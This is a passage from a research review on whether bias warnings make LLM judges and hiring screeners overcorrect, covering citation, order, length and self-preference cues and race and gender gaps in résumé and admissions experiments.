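GPT-5.5's signed bias went from +0.33 without a warning to about −0.2 with a mild one. This is not a clear case of overcorrection, because the answers differed in quality as well as citations. The plain ones were slightly better, and the judges evidently detected this. Even without a warning, Claude chose the plain answer in these pairs by almost four to one, although it strongly favoured citations when the content was identical. GPT-5.5 could therefore have chosen plain answers for their quality once it stopped giving weight to citations. Most of the verdicts that the cited answers lost after the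 warning became ties, and the plain answers' share rose by only four points.

The published tables do not include results for the mild warning on pairs with identical content, which would settle whether judges overcorrect. The mild warning is the most likely to leave a visible reversal of the judges' preference, because stronger warnings made them call so many ties that one had little chance to appear.

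In a related test without a warning, the same three judges preferred a plain answer to one with added filler between 92% and almost 100% of the time. The newer judges in Lukassen and colleagues' study also marked padding down. A prompt that tells such judges to ignore length could therefore push them in the wrong direction.

### A two-step remedy

*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* also tested a way for judges to ignore citations but still assess quality. A model first turns each answer into a record with fixed fields, such as the final answer, the supporting facts, the links in the reasoning and any missing support. The record leaves out source titles, citation marks and other presentation details. The judge then compares the two records without seeing the original answers.

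With this procedure, the five judges picked the better answer in 96.5% to 100% of the moderate-gap comparisons, about as often as they did without a warning. On the equal pairs, the three commercial judges called a tie every time. No single prompt in the main tests worked as well on both kinds of pairs for Claude or DeepSeek. GPT-5.5 came close with the correctness-first prompt alone, so the procedure does not improve every judge enough to justify using it.

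The effect on rankings can be large. In a small tournament between four ways of producing answers, GPT-5.5 without a warning gave complete answers 98% of the possible points when they had citations and 67% when they didn't. With the two-step procedure, both scored 83%. DeepSeek kept a slight preference for citations, choosing the cited version 23 times and the plain one 5 times in 400 direct comparisons.

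The procedure costs five to six times as much as an ordinary verdict, or about $20 per 1,000 comparisons with GPT-5.5. It may also succeed on the moderate-gap pairs partly because those pairs differ in missing support, and the record has a field for missing support. The paper acknowledges that the first step may therefore do much of the judging before the comparison begins. An earlier version that preserved only correctness removed the influence of citations but could also discard the differences in support. The procedure therefore depends on knowing in advance which kinds of quality matter, and may do less well when an answer is better in a way that no field records.

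### Warnings about order and length

The results on order seem contradictory if opinion questions and judging are grouped together. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models on several kinds of task, with and without a debiasing instruction. It reports that, compared with a prompt without the warning, the instruction produced a gain of 40.5 points on order effects and a loss of 4.4 points on judgment tasks. The researchers also wrote prompts that encouraged each bias, but used them only to study and alter activity inside the models.

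The large gain comes from survey questions, such as whether living standards will get better, stay the same or get worse. The models picked the first option 78% of the time, compared with 37% expected by chance. In the debiased version, the researchers added a note that the options were in random order and also shuffled them. The shuffling alone could explain much of the gain. If "get better" is always listed first, a model that always answers "get better" appears biased towards the first option. Once the options are shuffled, it no longer does, with or without a note.

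On judgment tasks, too, the loss came from a general instruction to think carefully and rely on objective facts, not from a warning about a particular bias. In one task, the models read about a rival's failure and then estimated how likely a new product was to fail. Huang and colleagues scored an answer as accurate if it matched the one the model gave without the biasing detail. Accuracy fell by as much as 21 points for some biases and rose by up to 8 for others. A lower score could mean that more of the bias remained, that the model had overcorrected, or that the instruction had changed its answers for some other reason.

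The result most relevant to AI judges is that the order warning had a negligible effect. In 100 comparisons between two answers, the three models' choices depended on the order in 30%, 56% and 66% of cases. The warning told the models that the order was random and irrelevant, and that they should focus only on the quality of the content. On average, accuracy fell by 1.1 points and the measure of independence from position fell by 0.9. GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B are old models, so a current judge might respond differently, but a plainly worded warning clearly isn't guaranteed to work.

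An earlier experiment used shorter warnings and many more comparisons. Sumita, Takeuchi and Kashima (2024), in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to answer "while being aware of order bias", and gave similar warnings about five other biases. The order warning didn't specify whether the bias favored the first or second answer. For each bias, the models compared 6,000 pairs twice, covering every pair among 16 answers to each of 50 questions. The models are obsolete, but the results include two interesting shifts.

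Before the warning, GPT-4 slightly preferred the second answer, picking it in both orders for 9.0% of pairs and the first answer in both orders for 6.2%. After the warning, those figures were 11.0% and 4.3%. Order decided about 15% of pairs both before and after, but the preference for the second answer more than doubled, from 2.8 to 6.7 points. This is consistent with GPT-4 correcting for the more familiar preference for the first answer, which it didn't have.

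Sumita and colleagues describe the change as not significant. A shift that large would rarely occur by chance in 6,000 independent pairs, but these pairs aren't independent because they reuse the same answers to only 50 questions. An instruction unrelated to order bias, which asked GPT-4 to answer as most people would, also moved the tilt in the same direction, to 4.3 points. Part of the shift may therefore come from adding any sentence to the prompt. The result is too weak to show that warnings misdirect AI judges, but it is a reason to run the test on current ones.

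The length warning also reversed GPT-4's slight preference for longer answers, which it chose 53.1% of the time without the warning and 48.9% with it. GPT-3.5 chose them more often when warned, going from 59.6% to 61.9%. Both changes are hard to interpret because the answers came from different models and differed in quality as well as length. The warning turned GPT-4 from fair to biased if the longer answers were better slightly more often than not, but it helped if they were slightly worse.

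Formatting was the largest bias Soumik measured, but it has received less attention. Soumik suggests telling judges to disregard it, but none of the nine remedies Soumik compared was a warning. Yin and colleagues did warn judges about formatting, but the warning could not improve accuracy much because the judges were already right more than 90% of the time.

No clear reversal appeared in the experiments by Yin, Huang, Sumita and their colleagues or in the one with TraceJudgeBench. The results changed sign for GPT-5.5 with the mild citation warning and for GPT-4 with the length warning, but in both comparisons the answers differed in more than the cue.

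### Self-preference and leniency

Sumita and colleagues separated self-preference from answer quality by labelling one of two answers "(You)", regardless of who wrote it, and then moving the label to the other. After a warning, the share of pairs in which GPT-3.5 followed the label fell from 7.6% to 5.2%, while GPT-4's share barely changed, from 2.5% to 2.7%. But the score counts only pairs in which the model picks the labelled answer both times, so a model that started to avoid the label would get zero, the same score as an unbiased model.

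The same flaw affects their most successful warning, which was about majority opinion. With the warning, GPT-3.5 followed a made-up majority in 26% of pairs, down from 52%, and GPT-4 did so in 14%, down from 21%. These are substantial improvements, but a model that had started voting against the majority would have scored just as well.

*Breaking the Mirror* (2025) tried to reduce self-preference by altering a model's internal activity while it judged news summaries. This reversed up to 97% of the verdicts in which a judge had undeservedly favoured its own summary, and worked better than a prompt. The test set also includes cases where other models agreed that the judge's own summary was better, so researchers could use it to test whether a warning makes a judge reject its own good summaries.

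A judge that overcorrects for leniency would reject good work. *OSReward* (2026) found that judges of computer-use agents, which operate software on a person's behalf, often accept an unfinished task as a success. This mistake made up two-thirds of all errors and was the most common one for every judge. Telling the judges to check explicitly that the task is complete might help, but *OSReward* leaves that test to future work.

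The nearest evidence comes from instructions to be strict in general. *SLMJury* (2026) asked small language models to mark solutions right or wrong under six different personas. A strict persona lowered Phi-4-mini's accuracy by about 12% when the model could reason at length, because it began to reject correct solutions. When it had to answer almost at once, the persona made hardly any difference. The best judges barely changed under any persona. Phi-4-mini's result shows that an instruction to be strict can make a judge too strict, but it is not a clear case of overcorrection, since the instruction named no bias and the model may not have been too lenient to begin with.

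*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) compared an AI judge of answers about videos with a consensus of human markers, and found that examples of strict marking did not make the judge harsher than people. When most of the example verdicts in the prompt were acceptances, the judge accepted far more answers than people did. When three-quarters were rejections, it accepted 58.0% of answers on one set, while people accepted 56.5%. The experiment did not include prompts with a higher share of rejections.

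## Evaluators told not to discriminate: the evidence from hiring

Researchers told language models not to discriminate before they began warning AI judges about citations and formatting, and one of those early experiments produced a clear overcorrection. Researchers usually use a paired test, in which they put a name common among Black Americans on one copy of a résumé and a name common among white Americans on another, then ask the model about each copy separately. If the model would interview 60% of the applicants with Black names and 50% of those with white names, the gap is 10 percentage points. The gap is a signed bias, and only pairs in which the two copies get different answers affect it.

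### Two early experiments

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published two experiments that compared decisions with and without an instruction not to discriminate.

In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) wrote prompts in which a law professor asks whether to admit a student to a popular class. Each prompt gave the student's race, sex, exam score and grade average. They changed only the race, from Black to white, and compared how likely the model was to say yes. In a second version, the professor also asked for a recommendation that was fair and "in no way based on the race or gender of the student". In a third, the model also reasoned about how to avoid discrimination before it answered.

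Without the instruction, a model with 52 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) was about 15 points less likely to admit a Black student than a white one; with it, the model was about 5 points more likely to. A model with 175 billion parameters went from 3 points against Black students to 7 points in their favour when it received the instruction and reasoned first. Both models overcorrected, and the larger one ended up more biased than it began.

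The effect of the instruction depended on how much training the model had received. Ganguli and colleagues tested the larger model at several stages of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it further. After 50 training steps, the model given the instruction still disfavoured Black students by 15 points. It treated the two groups equally at about 600 steps and favoured Black students by 10 points at 1,000. Without the instruction, further training narrowed the gap but never closed it.

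This is the best evidence so far that a warning can make a language model overcorrect, but it comes from asking one kind of question to models that are now very old. Ganguli and colleagues did not systematically vary the wording, and they stated each student's race explicitly, which few real applications do.

A similar instruction caused no reversal on questions about stereotypes. In one of them, a grandfather and his grandson are trying to book a cab on a phone, and the model has to say which of them was uncomfortable using it. The question doesn't give enough information to tell, so the right answer is "can't be determined". The instruction cut the larger model's bias score by about 43%, or 84% with reasoning. Anantaprayoon, Kaneko and Okazaki (2025), in *Intent-Aware Self-Correction for Mitigating Social Biases in Large Language Models*, gave the same instruction to three later models,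 and again the bias shrank without changing direction. GPT-4o-mini's score, for example, fell from 0.115 to 0.056 on a scale from −1 to 1. A cautious model can always choose the neutral answer to these questions, much as the judges warned about citations chose ties, but a yes-or-no decision about one applicant has no neutral option.

In the second Anthropic experiment, *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) asked Claude 2.0 to make 70 kinds of decision, including job offers, loans and visas, while varying the person's age, race and gender. The model started from a different baseline than in the first experiment, favouring women and non-white people over white men and disfavouring people over 60 even without an instruction.

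Several instructions reduced these gaps. One of the most effective told the model that the law forbids discrimination, and another asked it to imagine a profile without the personal details. With these instructions, the average discrimination score fell to about 0.15, enough to turn a 50% chance of a yes into about 54%. The model's decisions otherwise changed little, correlating at about 0.92 with those it made without an instruction. In this case, the warnings reduced favouritism towards disadvantaged groups instead of creating it.

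### Adding realistic job details

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether instructions not to discriminate still work when a prompt looks more like a real hiring task. They took real résumés from information technology workers, changed only the names and pronouns, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. The simple prompt included little about the employer, and the realistic one added the company's name, job locations and a description of its culture from its careers page.

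Every prompt also contained one of four instructions. The first was a short reminder that discrimination is illegal. The second, adapted from Tamkin and colleagues, forbade discrimination for or against historically disadvantaged groups. The third asked the model to check for hidden assumptions and for job requirements that might needlessly exclude protected groups. The fourth, which was much longer, warned that a hiring system might favour one group "even with good intentions" and ruled out favouritism in either direction.

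The table shows how many percentage points higher the interview rate is for Black candidates than for white ones in four of the models. The first row averages the results for the four instructions in the simple prompt, and the other rows use the realistic prompt with details about Meta.

| Prompt and instruction | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | Mistral Small 24B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
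| Simple, average of all four | 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Meta, discrimination is illegal | 11.3 | 6.3 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| Meta, no discrimination for or against | 7.1 | 10.8 | 7.1 | 4.1 |
| Meta, check hidden assumptions | 7.5 | 5.4 | 9.6 | 14.9 |
| Meta, no favouritism in either direction | 9.6 | 11.3 | 8.3 | 13.0 |

The published rates for the three commercial models imply only 240 decisions per group, so chance could explain a difference of a few points between two instructions. The direction of the bias is much more certain. Karvonen and Marks tested seven models with the Meta details, and all 28 combinations of model and instruction favoured Black candidates. The models mostly favoured women over men too, usually by less. Gaps in the simple prompt were generally small, but GPT-4o favoured women by nearly 7 points there when told to check for hidden assumptions.

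Explicitly banning favouritism toward disadvantaged groups did not reliably reduce the bias. Across the three commercial models, the race gap averaged 9.0 points under the two instructions that ruled out favouritism in both directions and 6.9 points under the other two. If the models had favoured Black candidates only because they treated the warning as a request to help those candidates, the two-sided instructions should have reduced the gap.

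Karvonen and Marks suspected that text from Meta's careers page was causing the gaps, because it praised varied backgrounds and perspectives. They deleted the passages about diversity, but the gaps stayed about the same size. The models also favoured Black and female candidates when the employer was General Motors, or Palantir hiring in Texas.

The models' written reasons did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks searched them for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, but found no mention of race or gender in any condition with a significant gap. They then looked at 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when the name changed. In one pair, each explanation seemed reasonable on its own, but the same experience counted for one candidate and against the other. Claude recommended an interview for "Tamika Williams", calling her military and government experience transferable,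 but rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly because his experience was mainly in government and the military.

### Closer decisions leave more room for bias

Karvonen and Marks conclude that realistic details make the instructions fail. Another possible explanation is that the simple prompt made acceptance too easy for a bias to show. When a model accepts nearly everyone, a name can hardly change the outcome. Tamkin and colleagues had anticipated this problem, so they measured gaps in log odds instead of raw acceptance rates. Log odds stretch out differences between probabilities near 0% or near 100%.

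With the simple prompt, the four open models (which anyone can download) accepted between 86% and 95% of candidates. With the Meta details, Mistral's acceptance rate fell from 87% to 40% and its average race gap grew to 11.6 points. Gemma-3 12B's rate fell from 86% to 54% and its gap grew to 10.3 points. Gemma-2 27B and Gemma-3 27B still accepted about 80% or more, and their gaps were only 2.1 and 3.9 points.

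The same explanation fits another result, which Karvonen and Marks call surprising. When models gave a brief reason before their decision, most of the race gap disappeared, but it returned when the prompt asked for only the top 10% of candidates. Gemini's figures show why this might happen:

| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with Meta details | Candidates accepted | Average race gap |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no only | 49% | 8 points |
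| Brief reasoning first | 87% | 0 points |
| Brief reasoning, top 10% only | 47% | 7 points |

Reasoning may therefore have made Gemini judge candidates more favorably without making it fairer. If so, the instructions may have worked no better in the simple prompt, where the bias was unlikely to show.

### No prompt without a warning

These results show that a warned model can favour disadvantaged groups, but not that the warning caused this preference. Every prompt in Karvonen and Marks's experiments contained one of the four instructions, so the results don't show how the same models would have judged the same résumés without one. The instructions might have created the preference, reduced a larger one or had no effect.

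Karvonen and Marks's experiment on editing a model's internal representations does not settle the question either. A model processes text as long lists of numbers called activations. Using profiles from Tamkin and colleagues' dataset, Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations for Black people and for white people separately, and took the difference between the two averages as a "direction" for race. They found a direction for gender in the same way. While a model read a résumé, they moved its activations along each direction to the midpoint between the two groups, so that the model would treat every candidate as halfway between them.

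This editing worked much better than the instructions. In all four open models, it reduced the average gaps to below 2.5 points, and usually to below 1. It also worked when the only sign of race was a college affiliation, such as Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, which are not. The models' scores on a standard test of knowledge fell only slightly, by 0.1 to 3.7 points. But the editing also changed how strict some models were. Gemma-3 12B, for instance, accepted 67% of candidates instead of 54%.

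Higher acceptance rates cannot explain the whole improvement, because Mistral accepted fewer candidates after the editing and its race gap still nearly vanished. The results are good evidence that the gaps depended on how the models represented race. But editing would remove the gap whether a model used that representation because of its training or because an instruction drew attention to it, so the results do not show which was the cause.

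### Whether training produced the lean

If training is responsible, models should show a similar lean without a warning. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested this on fourteen models with a prompt that did not mention bias. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for real entry-level job postings, with Black names on one half and white names on the other.

GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 points, slightly more than the gap a large field study found among American employers. None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured white names. Nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested for gender favoured women.

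Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to train out the original bias first reversed it and then, as methods improved, moved some models back to neutral. OpenAI's models fit this explanation: GPT-4o-mini (2024) favoured Black names by 0.61 points, and GPT-5.4-mini (2026) had no clear gap. But the evidence for a change between generations depends on a single older model, and Tamkin and colleagues had already found Claude 2.0 favouring non-white people in 2023. A model's size or its developer's methods may matter as much as its release date. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap in favour of Black names, while the larger Llama-3.3-70B, released four months later, had almost none.

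The audit shows that models can lean towards Black and female applicants without a warning, but its gaps are much smaller than those in the Meta prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black names by 0.37 points in the audit, compared with an average of 8 points in the Meta prompts. Closer decisions in the Meta prompts cannot explain this difference, because Gemini accepted only 40% of candidates in the audit. Something else in the Meta prompts must have enlarged the gap. It may have been the instruction, but it could also have been the real résumés, the pronouns or the company description.

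*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) found a similar lean in models choosing between equally qualified candidates. The models picked women and Black candidates more often than men and white candidates, even when they were allowed not to choose. The study suggests this may be an overcorrection for the bias against minority groups found in earlier research. If so, the overcorrection came from developers while they were building the models, not from a model responding to a warning.

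Other text in the prompt can also change the gap. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, asked six small open models to rate from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate. Each job had two advertisements, one with inclusive phrases such as "structured, bias-aware evaluation" and one with phrases such as "seamless cultural fit", which can be a coded way of excluding people.

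| Candidate | Inclusive advertisement | Coded exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 |
| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 |

Kitahara and Yamaguchi call the pattern in the inclusive column "prosocial overcorrection". The job titles, models and candidates are the same in both columns, so the wording must have widened the gap between Black and white candidates from 0.09 to 1.29 points. This makes it more plausible that an instruction about fairness could widen it too.

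These results don't establish overcorrection, though. The test had no neutral advertisement, so it cannot show that the models began with a bias against Black candidates and then came to favor them. An advertisement that welcomes people from underrepresented backgrounds also gives a recruiter a sensible reason to recommend it more strongly to them, and the models had little other basis for their scores because race was the only information they had about each candidate. Mistral also departed from the pattern, scoring non-white candidates 1.27 points lower than white ones when given the coded advertisements.

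### Other comparisons with and without a warning

More recent studies have made the comparison missing from Karvonen and Marks's work, but they used small models, and their measures cannot show whether a bias has reversed. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) asked two models to accept or reject invented applicants whose names suggested that they were white, Black, Latino or Asian. Their bias score measures how much decisions about applicants with the same qualifications vary with race, from 0 (no variation) to 50.

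Telling Gemma 2B not to discriminate raised its hiring score from 8.55 to 20.34. The score does not show the direction of the bias, so the model may have favoured white and Asian applicants more strongly than before or switched to favouring Black and Latino applicants.

Some of the other instructions lowered the bias score mainly by making the model give nearly every applicant the same decision. When Nguyen and Tan wrote that it was "very important" for race not to influence the decision, Gemma rejected every applicant, which produced a perfect score of zero. Telling LLaMA 3.2 3B not to discriminate cut its score from 26.79 to 1.79, mainly because it then accepted almost everyone. Both are extreme cases of resolution loss, so a paired test needs to report acceptance rates as well as gaps.

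In *Can Fairness Be Prompted?*, Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro (2026) tested three warnings on models that recommend jobs or news. They replaced "this user" in the prompt with a pronoun or a social role, such as "a senior citizen", and measured how much the recommendations changed. Unfairness here means that the recommendations changed more for some groups than for others.

One of the three warnings cut a measure of unfairness between age groups by 74% in Llama 3.1's job recommendations. But all three increased the disparity between pronouns in Gemma 2's job recommendations, from 0.061 to between 0.167 and 0.180. Naming gender as the bias to avoid reduced this disparity in Llama and Mistral but produced the largest disparity in Gemma. The measure does not show which gender gained. Rotar and colleagues give one example that looks like overcorrection, in which a warned model recommended mainly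 news about women after the prompt referred to the user as "her".

### Whether favouring a disadvantaged group is a bias

Not everyone accepts the standard used so far, that a gap of zero is fair. Ganguli and colleagues write that favouring Black students may be desirable where a decision is meant to correct for historical injustice and local law allows it. A defender of this view could add that someone who faced discrimination may have worked harder to build an identical résumé. In that case, group membership is evidence about merit, and ignoring it would undervalue the candidate.

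Gao and colleagues disagree, arguing that a screener that systematically favours any group fails the basic requirement of equal treatment. A name is also a crude guide to the obstacles a particular person has faced. Kitahara and Yamaguchi leave the moral question open but point out that favouring a disadvantaged group may create legal risk. Under an American rule of thumb, a group's selection rate raises suspicion if it is below 80% of another group's. With the Meta details and the longest instruction, Gemini would have interviewed 37.1% of white candidates and 48.3% of Black ones, a ratio of 77%.

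Tamkin and colleagues leave the dispute unresolved and present their instructions as a way for companies and governments to control how much positive discrimination a model shows. Later results suggest that this was optimistic. Even an employer that approves of favouring disadvantaged groups would want to decide when and by how much. The models Karvonen and Marks tested favoured these groups after being expressly told not to, and gave reasons that never mentioned race or gender.

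## Why a warned model might overshoot

A judge could lean against a surface cue after a warning for at least four reasons. It may apply to itself a general description of biased judges that does not fit it. It may treat the warning as an instruction to judge against the cue. The warning may make it less willing to name a winner, which can look like overcorrection in some tests. Or training may already have biased it against the cue, so the warning adds little.

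In the earlier formula, *b* is the judge's bias towards the cue and *c* is its correction. The explanations differ over what happens to *c*:

| Explanation | The correction *c* | A judge with no bias | Harsher wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned description | Matches the bias judges usually have | Starts to lean against the cue | Changes little |
| Push against the cue | Grows with the force of the wording | Starts to lean against the cue | Adds to the lean |
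| Caution | Is zero, but the judge needs a larger gap to name a winner | Gives more ties or lower scores | Adds more of them |
| Earlier training | Is close to zero | Hardly changes | Changes little |

More than one of these could be true of the same judge.

### Applying a learned description

A model may have learned from its training text that judges tend to favour answers that are long, contain citations or appear first. If a warning leads the model to correct for the bias described in that text instead of its own, it will overcorrect whenever its own bias is smaller.

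The first premise is safe to assume, since researchers have written about these biases for years. Yin and colleagues suggest something close to the second, that models already encode knowledge about biases but do not use it by default, and that a warning makes the bias salient at the right moment. They offer this to explain why warnings help, but the effect depends on which knowledge the warning activates. Any judge would benefit from knowing how to judge fairly, but if the warning activates only knowledge of which way judges usually lean, it helps only a judge that leans that way.

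The third premise is the doubtful one, because judges differ in their biases. In *BIASSCOPE*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) built a system that searches for a judge's biases automatically. A larger model rewrites wrong answers to include a suspected cue, studies the judge's explanations for its mistakes, and proposes new cues to test. Across seven small open models, the system found 14 to 48 biases per judge, including preferences for novel information and for answers that match a source word for word. These counts are generous because any rise in the error rate was enough to confirm a bias. The system also added cues only to wrong answers, so it could not detect biases against a feature. Still, a standard list of five or ten biases is unlikely to describe every judge well.

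Even a single cue can bias the same judge in both directions. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* added each part of its citation blocks to answers separately. Without a warning, GPT-5.5 had a signed bias of +0.74 towards the full block and +0.59 towards source labels alone. But its bias was −0.48 when the block was an empty shell and −0.84 when it repeated the evidence without naming a source. The description "judges favour cited answers" is therefore correct for only the first two results.

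This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. If it is right, a warning that names a bias without giving its direction should push every judge away from the answer that the bias usually favors. In the experiment by Sumita and colleagues, GPT-4 did lean further towards the second answer after a warning about order. But an unrelated instruction moved it the same way, and a length warning made GPT-3.5 choose longer answers more often, the opposite of what the explanation predicts.

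### Pushing against the cue

Developers train models to follow instructions, so a model might treat "do not favour answers with citations" much like "do not choose answers with citations". It would then turn away from cited answers without estimating its own bias. A fair judge would shift as far as a biased one, and a forceful enough warning would reverse any bias.

The university admissions experiment by Ganguli and colleagues fits this explanation best. When given the instruction, their larger model went from disfavouring Black students to favouring them as its training on human feedback progressed. Such training also makes models better at following instructions. But we would expect the same reversal if the model relied on a learned description of the bias, because most writing about racial discrimination in America describes bias against Black people. The researchers did not vary how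 forcefully the instruction was worded, which might have distinguished the two explanations.

The citation results are evidence against a simple push away from citations. As the wording in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* became stricter, verdicts for cited answers became ties rather than verdicts for plain ones. DeepSeek's results are the strongest evidence, because in one comparison it had almost no bias to correct. Without a warning, it chose the cited version 4 times in 400, chose the plain version once, and otherwise called a tie. Either a push against citations or a learned description should have produced some wins for the plain version, but under the correctness-first prompt, DeepSeek called a tie all 400 times. A prompt that didn't allow ties would show whether they had concealed a weak push.

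Karvonen and Marks's hiring results also fit this explanation poorly, because explicitly banning favouritism in either direction did not narrow the gap.

A judge can only correct for a cue that it is still processing, and some evidence from models' activations suggests that an instruction to disregard something does not remove it from the model's processing. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked Claude models to write a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". The models' activations represented the word less strongly when they were told not to think about it than when they were told to, but still more strongly than when nobody had mentioned it. A warning about citations may likewise keep citations active while the judge reads. They would then be available to influence the verdict in either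 direction, though the experiment does not show that they do influence it.

### Examples that push verdicts one way

Clearer evidence shows that the content of a prompt can change a judge's verdicts without any estimate of bias. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* tested a small judge, Llama 3.1 8B, that decides whether an answer about a video matches the correct one. Its prompt included four worked examples, each with a verdict. The researchers kept the answers fixed, changed the examples, and compared the judge's verdicts with a human consensus on 200 answers from each of two datasets.

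| Accepted examples | NExT-QA: judge accepts | NExT-QA: people accept | MSVD-QA: judge accepts | MSVD-QA: people accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 58.0% | 56.5% | 64.0% | 63.5% |
| 2 of 4 (first set) | 55.5% | 56.5% | 61.5% | 63.5% |
| 2 of 4 (second set) | 55.0% | 56.5% | 66.0% | 63.5% |
| 3 of 4 | 86.0% | 56.5% | 83.0% | 63.5% |

With three accepted examples, the judge became far too lenient. On NExT-QA it wrongly accepted 66 answers and wrongly rejected only 7, whereas with the other sets of examples the two kinds of error were about equally common. Three rejected examples did not make it too strict.

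The researchers suggest that the judge already leans towards accepting answers. Examples of accepted answers would then add to this lean, while examples of rejected answers would first have to cancel it. But their figures do not show such a lean. With balanced examples, the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than people did on NExT-QA and almost exactly as many on MSVD-QA. The judge picks whichever of "Yes" and "No" gets the higher internal score, so the researchers could have tested the idea by recording the gap between those scores, but they did not.

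The lenient result also comes from a single set of examples, which had a different mix of question types from the others. That difference is unlikely to explain a jump of 20 to 30 points, but it leaves some doubt about the size of the effect. The study also used examples of verdicts rather than warnings about what to avoid. Still, it suggests that pushing a judge in opposite directions need not have equal effects. A warning against leniency might have a much larger or smaller effect than a warning against harshness, even with the same wording and the same judge.

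### Becoming more cautious

A warning also implies that an apparent difference between two answers may not be real. A judge might respond by requiring a larger gap before it names a winner, or by lowering its scores. Ties would become more common whether the cue was on the better or the worse answer, and the signed bias would shrink towards zero without crossing it. If the prompt forced a choice, most of the effect would disappear.

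The best support for this explanation comes from the research on citation warnings, where Claude called many ties on the moderate-gap pairs even though the correctness-first prompt did not ask for them. But a stricter prompt did not always make a model more cautious. Gemma-3-12B called a tie in 57% of cases under the correctness-first prompt and in 48% under the stricter one that required ties.

The judges' written reasons do not show whether such ties reflect caution or a successful correction. On pairs with identical content, GPT-5.5 mentioned sources or citations in 96.5% of its explanations for ties, compared with 40% for Claude and 16% for DeepSeek. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* interprets this to mean that a judge can notice a cue without using it, but does not treat the explanations as proof of what caused the verdict.

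Caution fits the behaviour of the small model that rejected every applicant after reading that it was "very important" to ignore race. But it does not explain the reversals in decisions about people. A model that became stricter with everyone would admit fewer Black and white students, which could change the size of the gap but not which group the model favours.

### A lean that was already there

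Developers try to train common biases out of their models. If that training goes too far, a model will lean against the cue even without a warning, and a researcher who tests only warned models may blame the warning. This is easy to check by also testing the model without the warning. If training is the cause, the lean should already be present and change little when the warning is added.

Training could explain several results that appeared without a warning. Most of the later models that Gao and colleagues audited favoured Black names under a prompt that did not mention bias, and the newer judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested marked down fake citations without being warned about them. But training cannot be the whole explanation when the same model's behaviour changes with the prompt. Ganguli and colleagues' models reversed the direction of their bias when they received the instruction,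 and GPT-5.5 strongly favoured citations until it was warned not to.

Training can also bias a model without any attempt to remove an earlier bias. Huang and colleagues attribute the preference for first-listed options and long or agreeable answers to training on human ratings, which rewards whatever raters like. A later dislike of padding could arise the same way if raters came to find long answers tiresome. The model would then have learned a new preference rather than overcorrected an old one.

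### What could count as a model's naive theory

In the flexible correction model, people correct for a bias according to how they believe it affects them. For a language model, the nearest equivalent to this belief could be the estimate it gives when asked about its bias, or a pattern learned in training that shapes its response to a warning, even if it cannot describe that pattern. Petty and Wegener's approach suggests that either one counts as such a belief if it predicts the direction and size of the correction.

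The warning's description of the bias is a poor candidate for the judge's own theory of it. When Yin and colleagues tell a judge about the tendency to favour longer answers, they give it a theory of the bias along with the request to correct for it. A judge that then marks down long answers may be relying only on the prompt's account of judges in general.

Models also differ from people in motivation. People correct for bias only if they want to be fair, and some of the Ohio State students seem to have stopped trying after their team lost to the speaker's former university. A model can follow an instruction to be fair without wanting anything. Its training determines how strongly the instruction affects it, and the effect may depend on differences in wording that wouldn't matter to a person.

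Effort has a closer parallel in models. People who are trying to remember a number have less attention for a judgment. Similarly, a model that must answer at once has less opportunity to reason than one that can work through the problem in writing first. But more reasoning may not make a model's correction more accurate. Ganguli and colleagues' larger model favoured Black students by 7 points when it had both the instruction and time to reason.

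The timing also differs. The students in the 1998 experiments had already read the speech when they were told to disregard the speaker, so they had an impression to adjust. Yin and colleagues put the warning before the answers and suggest that it makes the judge discount scholarly cues before it reaches a verdict. If so, the warning changes how the judge reads the answers, and there is no earlier verdict to correct. Asking a judge to review its own verdict is closer to what the students did.

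Finally, people can sometimes feel their own bias. A teacher may notice that she likes a pupil and take that as a reason to distrust her judgment of him. Researchers have begun to test whether models have any comparable signal.

### Whether models know their own leanings

In the most relevant experiment, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (*Self-Interpretability*, 2025) asked models how much weight they give to each feature of a choice. They first trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat. Each character had random weights between −100 and +100 for five features, such as ceiling height. The training examples showed the characters' choices but never their weights.

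Plunkett and colleagues then worked out each model's actual weights from 5,000 new choices and, in separate conversations, asked it to report them. The reported and actual weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Common sense could not explain these correlations, because a character was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. On the same questions, the original models, without the training, had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01.

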